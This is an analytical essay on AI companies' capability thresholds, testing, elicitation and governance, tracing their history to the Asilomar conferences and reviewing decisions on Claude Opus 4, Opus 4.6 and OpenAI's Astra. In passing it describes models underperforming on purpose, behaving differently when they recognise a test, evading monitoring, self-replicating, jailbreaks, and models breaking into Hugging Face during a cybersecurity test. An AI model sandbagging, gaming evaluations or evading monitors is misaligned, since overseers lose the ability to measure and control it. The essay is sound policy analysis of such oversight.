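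"Counterfactual" in OpenAI's threshold means compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Without that fixed date, a company could compare each model only with the one before. If five models in a row each raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, each would seem to make little difference, even though the chance of success with the fifth would be ten points higher than in 2021.

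Both companies also have a threshold for weapons that don't exist yet. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. It also counts as Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI thinks that spreading the ability to create such a threat could lead to millions of deaths. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025 it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

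*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the levels in every area at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The September 2025 edition of the framework added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level when it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected.

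An assessor who applies this definition has to estimate the consequences of an ability as well as the ability itself. Anthropic and OpenAI do more of this estimating in advance by naming a type of user and a task, which makes their thresholds easier to test. But neither Anthropic's "significantly" nor OpenAI's "meaningful" is defined by a number, so careful assessors could disagree about whether a model that helps some novices a little meets the threshold.

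### Tests and elicitation

Because it would be too dangerous to give novices a model and see whether they produce a weapon, companies have to test something safer that is related to the threshold. OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The biological tests cover sensitive knowledge from the five stages, including how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. They also check whether a model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online.

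A high score doesn't prove that a novice could succeed, because answering written questions is very different from doing laboratory work. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't explain on paper why a procedure failed is unlikely to help someone fix it in the laboratory. When the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get the model to give dangerous help.

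OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few missed dangers. Improving one on a given test usually worsens the other, because a lower indicative threshold flags more harmless models as well as more dangerous ones. It makes sense to set the threshold low, since a false alarm leads to a follow-up study and perhaps a delay, while a miss could lead to the public release of a model that helps people build weapons.

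A low score is reassuring only if testers have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI runs the model at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The company tests a version that almost never refuses, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, its testers might also have to train the model further, as an attacker could. If a model underperforms on purpose, they have to find a method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

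Simple techniques can change the result a great deal. In best-of-N sampling, the tester asks for several answers and counts only the best. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A tester who asks once will record a 20% success rate, but an attacker who asks repeatedly and can recognise a good answer has an 89% chance of getting one. People also keep inventing scaffolds and prompting methods after testing ends. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

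### From the results to a decision

OpenAI puts the automated results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. It considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no score automatically determines the finding.

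If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the plausible ways it could cause severe harm once people are using it. For each one, they choose safeguards and a way to measure how well each safeguard works. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the protected model, but it now considers this approach flawed because a model might refuse every question in a test and still answer one that a cleverer attacker had worded differently. The company now assesses each safeguard separately. Its suggested methods include paying people to find jailbreaks (prompts that bypass the protections) and timing how long staff take to fix a new one.

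These findings go into a Safeguards Report. The advisory group can then recommend release, request more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more restricted release. It tries to choose measures that reduce the risk while disrupting the company's plans as little as possible.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group, which has no veto. A committee of the board oversees the process, and only the board can overrule the chief executive.

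Anthropic has put more emphasis on outside review. The first version of its policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI. Since February 2026 the company has published Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models together. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board, the power to request external review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust also receives regular briefings. External reviewers may catch mistakes that employees missed or had reason to overlook, but they have no veto either.

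Google DeepMind requires a safety case review before the external launch of any model that reaches a relevant Critical Capability Level. In a safety case, the developer has to show in detail how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Flynn and colleagues explain that the company's risk assessments also include an explicit judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

### What High and Critical require

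The two levels in OpenAI's framework differ mainly in when the safeguards must be ready. The requirements for biological and chemical weapons are as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| During development | Security controls of a High standard | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |
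| Before external release | Safeguards against misuse of a High standard | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI can keep a High model internally while staff are still building its protections against misuse, provided that the security controls are good enough. It considers a Critical model dangerous before release too, because outsiders could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could do harm without anyone telling it to. The safeguards must therefore work during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model.

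The requirements for High models vary by area. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model that can break into well-defended systems might get past the company's monitoring, which staff need to control every other risk. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI requires only the security controls.

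When OpenAI adopted these rules in April 2025, it had no Critical models and hadn't written a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before it needed that standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision in August 2026, but the company was still using the 2025 wording in September, when it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

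Safeguards during development can take a lot of computing power. For Astra, OpenAI required the strictest isolation for training and testing, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. The most serious alerts go straight to staff, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. By November 2026 the company was describing its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release.

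Google DeepMind also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research to a potentially destabilising degree. Flynn and colleagues write that the company already applies some mitigations before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

The phrase "sufficiently minimise" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, complained that the sections on safeguards mostly ignore the "level of assurance", meaning how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", although it judged the new version clearly better than the old one. OpenAI does set a target for how well each safeguard should perform, but it chooses the targets as it prepares each release, so outsiders can't tell from the framework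 what would count as failure.

### Room for growth between tests

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It tests again if a small update brings an unexpectedly large improvement, or if a change such as releasing the weights makes earlier reports out of date. Developers may keep training the model between tests, and it may cross a threshold before anyone checks again.

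Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations to raise the alarm before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In biology, for instance, testers could set the alarm at a score well below what they would expect from a model that could guide a novice through an attack. A model that scores above the alarm level may still be harmless, but the company knows to look more closely and prepare.

Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas on 17 April 2026 to find and assess less extreme risks sooner. A Tracked Capability Level is a level of ability that the company watches for in its own right, unlike an early-warning evaluation, which is a test. If the Critical level in some area were the ability to guide a novice through a whole attack, the Tracked level might be the ability to help with one difficult stage. That lesser ability could already do some damage, so a company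 that tracks it learns about a present risk and gets warning of a larger one.

Anthropic's first policy specified how early the warning should come, with a buffer of six times the effective compute. A model that doesn't trigger the warning should remain below the capability threshold even if its effective compute grows sixfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets twice as much out of each operation, the same number of operations counts as twice the effective compute.

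How much time this buys depends on the rate of growth. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the buffer lasts

ln 6 / ln *g* years.

A sixfold buffer lasts about nine months with tenfold annual growth and less than five with hundredfold growth. The company has to complete the next tests and finish any new safeguards within that time. If the safeguards take a year to build, the buffer is too small at either rate.

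To rely on the buffer, Anthropic had to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024 it reported that it couldn't do this with confidence. In one area, it hadn't explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

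The reassurance is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic excused the missing buffer by assuming that dangerous abilities wouldn't appear suddenly. A buffer is most valuable when they do, since developers then have no earlier trend from which to predict them. If abilities improve smoothly, developers can see a dangerous one coming and don't need much of a buffer.

### Weak tests and unclear rules

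A proxy test becomes much less useful once a model gets everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much more the model could do, and testers can no longer use the test to argue that the model is below a threshold. OpenAI also worried about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers.

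OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI also asked experts to assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system, so its conclusion that Astra was Critical didn't depend on the perfect score. Biologists would find it harder to replace an outdated test so quickly. New software flaws are disclosed every week, and a computer can check whether an attack works, whereas a new laboratory study needs people, equipment and time.

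Weak elicitation can hide an ability even when the test itself is good. Anthropic's October 2024 review, which also reported the problem with the buffer, found that some of the company's tests had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N sampling or asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models substantially, and began tracking such gaps systematically. The error can be large. If an indicative threshold were 50%, the example model that succeeds on 20% of attempts would fall below it when scored on single answers but exceed it when scored on the best of ten.

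The same review described an ambiguity in the rules. Anthropic's first policy had specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, the ability to complete long tasks without help. The company replaced them with tasks it considered a better measure of work that would take an expert two to eight hours. On one reading, the policy required the company to amend the text before changing the tests, so it may have broken its own rules.

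If a threshold is worded unclearly, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so their productivity could double well before the rate of progress does. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it had meant the rate of progress, which is probably harder to double.

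A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

The remaining shortfall in the 2024 review was that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. It said the extra days had improved the elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Doubling the interval might matter, though the three-day delay hardly does. If Anthropic tested only on a fixed schedule, a sixfold buffer would cover a three-month gap unless effective compute grew more than 1,296-fold a year (6⁴). For a six-month gap, the limit is 36-fold (6²).

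Anthropic concluded that none of the four shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk. It responded to three of them by changing or clarifying the policy, and to the fourth, weak elicitation, by changing its practices. Some of the policy changes were reasonable, since a promise to maintain a buffer that nobody can measure gives false confidence. But Anthropic had written the rules, run the tests and judged its own compliance, so it could resolve a missed requirement by relaxing it.

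## The historical link between the 2017 principles and the 2023 policies

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Neither policy mentions the Asilomar principles. The proposal that both companies acknowledged, which a small non-profit called ARC Evals published between the two policies, does not mention them either. The evidence that the principles influenced the policies is therefore indirect. A widely signed letter in March 2023 quoted the principles, and several people who shaped the policies had been at the conference.

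### What the first policies cite

None of the three documents mentions Asilomar, and the omission is more significant because they do name other sources. Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It also mentioned government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Many of its existing measures overlapped with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House that July.

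ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, published its own proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy. Under the proposal, a good policy states which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the developer relies on, how it will catch early signs of danger, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and its own Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

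In its first framework, OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked to the ARC Evals page. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to the ARC Evals outline. Both companies acknowledged ARC Evals, one collaborated with it directly, and a common structure emerged within three months. Its influence is therefore well documented, but there is no comparable evidence for the Asilomar principles.

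The nearest thing to a link between the principles and the policies is a remark by ARC Evals that a developer adopting such a policy has to "move from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". This describes well the step from Asilomar principles 19–21 to a capability threshold. However, many organisations had published AI principles by 2023, and ARC Evals didn't name any of them.

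### The letter calling for a pause

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the Importance principle almost in full, called the Asilomar list "widely-endorsed", and said that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop soon.

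The letter also demanded that confidence in a system's safety "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". This is close to the Risks principle, which the letter doesn't cite. Many of the principles' supporters signed the letter, including Selman, Soares, Price and Yampolskiy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also signed. In 2017 he had said that the centre's researchers and advisers helped develop the principles. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

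The principles were therefore still in use six months before Anthropic's policy, and people were using them to ask for safety rules. But the letter's rule is very different from a capability threshold, because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. It would have stopped a laboratory from training a somewhat more powerful model that was no help to anyone building a weapon, even though a scaling policy would have allowed it. It would also have allowed a smaller model with dangerous skills in biology, which a scaling policy would have stopped.

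ARC Evals intended scaling policies to appeal both to people who wanted moratoriums and to people who thought it was too early to worry. It argued that both groups could accept a rule that stops development when good tests find a dangerous ability and otherwise allows it to continue. Some readers were concerned that ARC Evals would seem to be offering the policies as a good substitute for an immediate pause or for regulation. In October it edited the page to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It added that its staff had differing views on pausing.

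Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. However, Anthropic derived the commitment from its safety levels, and the policy doesn't mention the letter. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, drew the connection on 14 October 2023 in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He complained that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy position, and offered scaling policies as the concrete proposal they lacked. His post came almost four weeks after the policy took effect, so it is better evidence of how people defended the policy than of why Anthropic adopted it.

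Altman, of OpenAI, had refused to sign the letter. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". A capability threshold provides that detail by specifying the point at which a developer has to stop. OpenAI didn't present its Preparedness Framework as Altman's answer to the letter, and it described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

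On 30 May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed a different, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of all three companies had therefore endorsed something close to the Risks principle before any of them published a safety framework. The statement doesn't mention Asilomar or a pause.

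The order of events also suggests that the policies did not originate with the letter. The Federation of American Scientists notes that ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. People were therefore already testing models for dangerous abilities when the letter appeared, so it can't have given companies the idea, though it may have made them keener to publish a policy.

### People who were at Asilomar

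The guest list Conn published has about 160 names. At least five of these people later had a part in the safety frameworks or the proposal behind them.

| Guest in 2017 | Later connection |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Supplied much of the content of the ARC Evals proposal |
| Holden Karnofsky | Helped with the framing of the ARC Evals proposal |
| Dario Amodei | Led Anthropic when it adopted its policy |
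| Sam Altman | Led OpenAI when it adopted its framework |
| Anca Dragan | Co-wrote Google DeepMind's account of its 2025 revision |

All the guests voted on the principles, so these five had almost certainly read the list, which means the policies weren't developed in complete ignorance of it. But this doesn't show that anyone thought of the principles again six years later, or even that all five supported principles 19 to 21. A principle needed only 90% support, so about 15 guests could have opposed it.

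A bigger difficulty is that the institute invited people because they already worked on such questions. On 5 January, before the main conference began, Amodei sat on a panel about what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence and how to avoid it, so he didn't learn from principle 21 that AI might be dangerous. Few people worked on AI safety in 2017, and a large proportion of them were at Asilomar, so almost any serious safety policy written in 2023 would have involved someone who had attended.

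Attending the 2017 Asilomar conference didn't reliably lead to a policy. Yann LeCun attended from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, published no policy with capability thresholds in 2023. Two other attendees, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later joined OpenAI's board but left before the company issued its framework.

The institute could have influenced the policies even if nobody consulted its principles. Christiano spoke at the workshop as one of the institute's grant winners, and Open Philanthropy helped sponsor the conference. Funding and introductions may have influenced the later policies more than the wording of the principles did, though a guest list isn't enough to measure the effect of either.

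### The other Asilomar conference

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 produced something much more like a capability threshold. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces the story to 1972, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed inserting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about what such hybrids might do. In 1974 a committee under Berg called for a moratorium on this research, the first voluntary one in molecular biology. The following February, about 140 scientists and a handful of lawyers and journalists met for four days to work out how to lift it.

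The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 decided that recombinant DNA research could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside one. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. A biologist who wanted this funding then had to classify an experiment and install the corresponding barriers. The guidelines therefore ranked both the danger of experiments and the precautions they required, which the 2017 principles do not do for AI.

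Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which drew partly on the containment rules of the 1970s. This links the first scaling policy to the 1975 Asilomar conference without involving the 2017 principles. The link is indirect, because Anthropic cites the biosafety levels and not the conference.

The analogy has limits. A laboratory can look up the level for a known germ, but a developer has to test each new model, and Anthropic meant its higher levels for systems that nobody had built. A germ's hazard is also fairly stable, while a better prompting method can make an existing model more dangerous within a day.

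The sequence was different too. The biologists stopped, wrote their rules and then resumed. The 2023 letter called on AI developers to do the same, but the companies wrote their rules while they continued to train models.

### Blue and Hogan's critique

The success of the 1975 Asilomar conference is disputed. Blue and Hogan accept that it improved laboratory safety but argue that it set a bad precedent for democracy, because a few experts chose which questions mattered, limited them to technical safety, and presented the answers to everyone else. This helped scientists avoid strict regulation. When many of the original organisers met again in 2000 with lawyers, ethicists and historians, they concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become polarised, assurances about containment had not settled the controversy over genetically modified food, and commercial interests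 had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

Blue and Hogan think the Future of Life Institute repeated the faults of the 1975 Asilomar conference and added new ones. The 2017 meeting was also by invitation, but this time many of the guests had a financial interest in the technology. Berg had warned in 2008 that publicly funded scientists needed to act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Blue and Hogan also complain that the biologists discussed hazards they understood, while the AI conference dwelt on extinction and neglected harms that AI was already causing.

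They get some facts about 2017 wrong. They give the attendance as over 1,000, about six times the number on the guest list. They name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among the people conspicuously absent, but Conn lists her in the group photograph. Another critic, Kate Crawford, spoke on the law panel, and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union was on the policy panel.

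These mistakes don't affect the main objection, which applies even more strongly to the safety frameworks. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners at least had a vote in 2017, whereas each company decided what to put in its own framework. The complaint about speculative dangers applies less well, because the frameworks cover specific abilities, such as helping a novice to make a known weapon, which brings them closer to the approach Blue and Hogan prefer.

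ARC Evals answered the charge of self-regulation by describing voluntary policies as practice for regulation. It expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies had set themselves. Blue and Hogan would reply that whoever writes the first rules also shapes the laws that follow. The laws that now draw on the companies' frameworks are consistent with both views. If legislators demand more than the companies had already promised, that would favor ARC Evals's view.

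### Descent, shared source or resemblance

The Future of Life Institute describes its principles as "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts", but it has an interest in thinking so and doesn't name the efforts. Blue and Hogan, who are hostile to the principles, agree that the principles set the agenda for later lists of this kind. That may well be right, but a capability threshold is a different kind of rule, so influence on later lists is weak evidence of influence on the thresholds.

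The 2023 policies are closest in content to principle 22, on self-improving and self-replicating AI. All three documents treat self-replication as a danger sign. Anthropic drafted five sample tasks to test for early signs of it, including writing a program that spreads across badly protected computers. A model that completed at least half of them would trigger the next level of safeguards. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild or do AI research entirely by itself, which the company feared could start an "intelligence explosion".

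The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, so the idea in both the principles and the policies could have come from older work. The rules also differ importantly in scope, since Principle 22 covers systems *designed* to improve or replicate themselves, while the policies cover any model that can do so, whatever its developer intended.

A more immediate precursor is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper that Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published in May 2023. They proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully, and that the results guide decisions about training, release and security. Anthropic adopted much of this four months later. The co-authors included Christiano, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Allan Dafoe, all of whom had been at Asilomar.

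Neither Anthropic's policy nor the ARC Evals proposal cites this paper, even though Christiano worked on it and advised on both. Their silence about Asilomar should therefore count for less than it first seems to. Suppose that authors who had drawn on the principles would have named them half the time. Someone who began with even odds on direct influence should lower the probability to

0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

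after reading one document that doesn't mention them. Three independent documents would lower it to 1/9. But these three had overlapping authors and advisers and referred to one another, so they are worth little more than one. If authors named their sources only a quarter of the time, the probability after one document would be 3/7, or about 43%. The starting odds are invented, and even odds are probably generous, since nothing else points specifically to the text of the principles.

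The best explanation for the evidence is that the principles and the policies had a common source. A small group of researchers and funders was already worried about very capable AI before 2017. Some of them helped to agree the principles, and some later worked out how to test models and what to do about the results. The principles may also have had a little influence through the pause letter, which made a halt in development a public issue that ARC Evals then responded to. There is no positive evidence that the policies drew directly on the text of the principles, though an early draft or a recollection from Christiano or Amodei could still provide some. But the model tests, the biosafety levels and the worry about catastrophe didn't depend on the principles, so the first policies would probably have looked much the same without them.

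## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Many of the hard decisions about capability thresholds since 2025 have concerned models that neither clearly had a dangerous ability nor clearly lacked it. Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 required staff to show that a model fell short of a threshold. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has made several decisions in the same way.

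The "cannot rule out" rule is the part of the frameworks closest to the Capability Caution principle. It stops a developer from assuming, without good grounds, that its new model lacks a dangerous ability. It also follows Price's reasoning about heart tests, since anyone who says the danger is absent has to prove it.

### Needless safeguards and missed dangers

A developer can err by putting safeguards on a harmless model or by releasing a dangerous one without them. The rule makes the first error more common and the second rarer. In an invented example, a company tests 100 models over several years, and 10 of them have a dangerous ability. The table compares two policies the company could follow.

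| Policy | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models given safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on proof | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Act unless the ability is ruled out | 9 | 1 | 30 |

The cautious policy prevents five misses and puts needless safeguards on 29 more models. It is therefore the better policy if a miss does more than 29/5, or 5.8, times as much harm as a needless set of safeguards. That is easily true if the miss involves a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but probably not if it involves an ability that mostly helps people write spam, so the rule makes more sense for some thresholds than for others.

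Nobody can rule out an ability with certainty. A model that could do 14% of a certain kind of task would still fail 20 independent test tasks in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. To exclude a success rate as low as 1% with the same 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to those tasks and the prompting methods they used.

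"Ruled out" must therefore mean that the chance the model has the ability is below some acceptable level. If a company sets that level extremely low, every advanced model will trigger the safeguards and the tests will no longer affect the decision, but if it sets the level high, it will again be waiting for something close to proof that the model is dangerous. When OpenAI invoked the rule for its Astra model in August 2026, it gave no probability, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards.

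### Biological weapons, 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never activated before. In one of its trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and the plans of those who had Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet. Acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good written plan, and Anthropic said it hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold. But it had clearly ruled this out for earlier models and could not do so for Opus 4, so it activated the safeguards provisionally.

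The company limited the scope of this precaution. Its new classifiers blocked a narrow class of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

Further testing was supposed to establish whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but the doubt persisted. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory studies gave better evidence but took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished, which makes it easy for a provisional measure to become permanent.

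Treating a model as dangerous reduces the danger only if the resulting protections are switched on and working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had lasted eleven months without anyone there noticing. The company then revised its estimate of the risk from known weapons for the earlier period.

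According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in June 2025 the company's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and it publicly outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It did the same for GPT-5 three weeks later.

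The rule was fairly easy for both companies to follow in 2025. They had built most of the safeguards beforehand, so neither had to give up a launch. Some biologists were refused answers to legitimate questions, but the general public could use the models immediately.

Google DeepMind responds more mildly to doubt. When a model reaches an early-warning level, the company has to prepare, but it doesn't have to treat that model as if it had already reached the Critical Capability Level. In the spring of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, and Google DeepMind decided to test more often and speed up its work on mitigations. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

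This is reasonable if the tests can distinguish a model that is close to the threshold from one that has reached it. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 suggests that in biology they often can't. Google DeepMind's published results also show little of this uncertainty. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for AI research as "CCL not reached", the same label a model far below the threshold would receive.

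### Anthropic's AI research threshold, February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a detailed case identifying the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

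Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, which left Anthropic with thin evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

Sixteen people is a very small sample for this purpose. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had said no, about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, since a sample that size would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A larger survey would have measured staff opinion more precisely, but opinion is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. METR (2026) also objected to Anthropic's framing of the survey, and found that the company had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one.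 It thought the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it probably wouldn't have agreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It was also relying on its own tests, which had found that the model couldn't do research in key domains, and on the absence of public reports of anyone using the model to automate one. Some of this evidence appeared only after people had started using Opus 4.6, so it couldn't have supported the decision to release the model. The rule is meant to settle such doubts before release.

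Under the reasoning Anthropic used for Opus 4, this much uncertainty might have been enough to count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic instead did much of what the threshold required without conceding that the model had reached it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, covering much of the same ground as the case it would have had to make if the threshold had been crossed.

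### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's Astra was the first model that the rule seriously delayed. Over a few days in early August 2026, internal tests showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and from experts' assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day, while testing continued. Earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

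Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI isolated and monitored Astra, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls to the outside testers.

These measures overlapped with an earlier pause. OpenAI had stopped some frontier training for two weeks after other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra had no part in that incident, but the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI kept certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

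By then the evidence was much stronger than in August. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, it got past the barrier meant to keep a web page from affecting the rest of the computer. The precaution of 7 August turned out to be justified. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, staff would have worked with a Critical model for more than three weeks under safeguards designed for a High one.

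On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. The Critical rating didn't prohibit this, because OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

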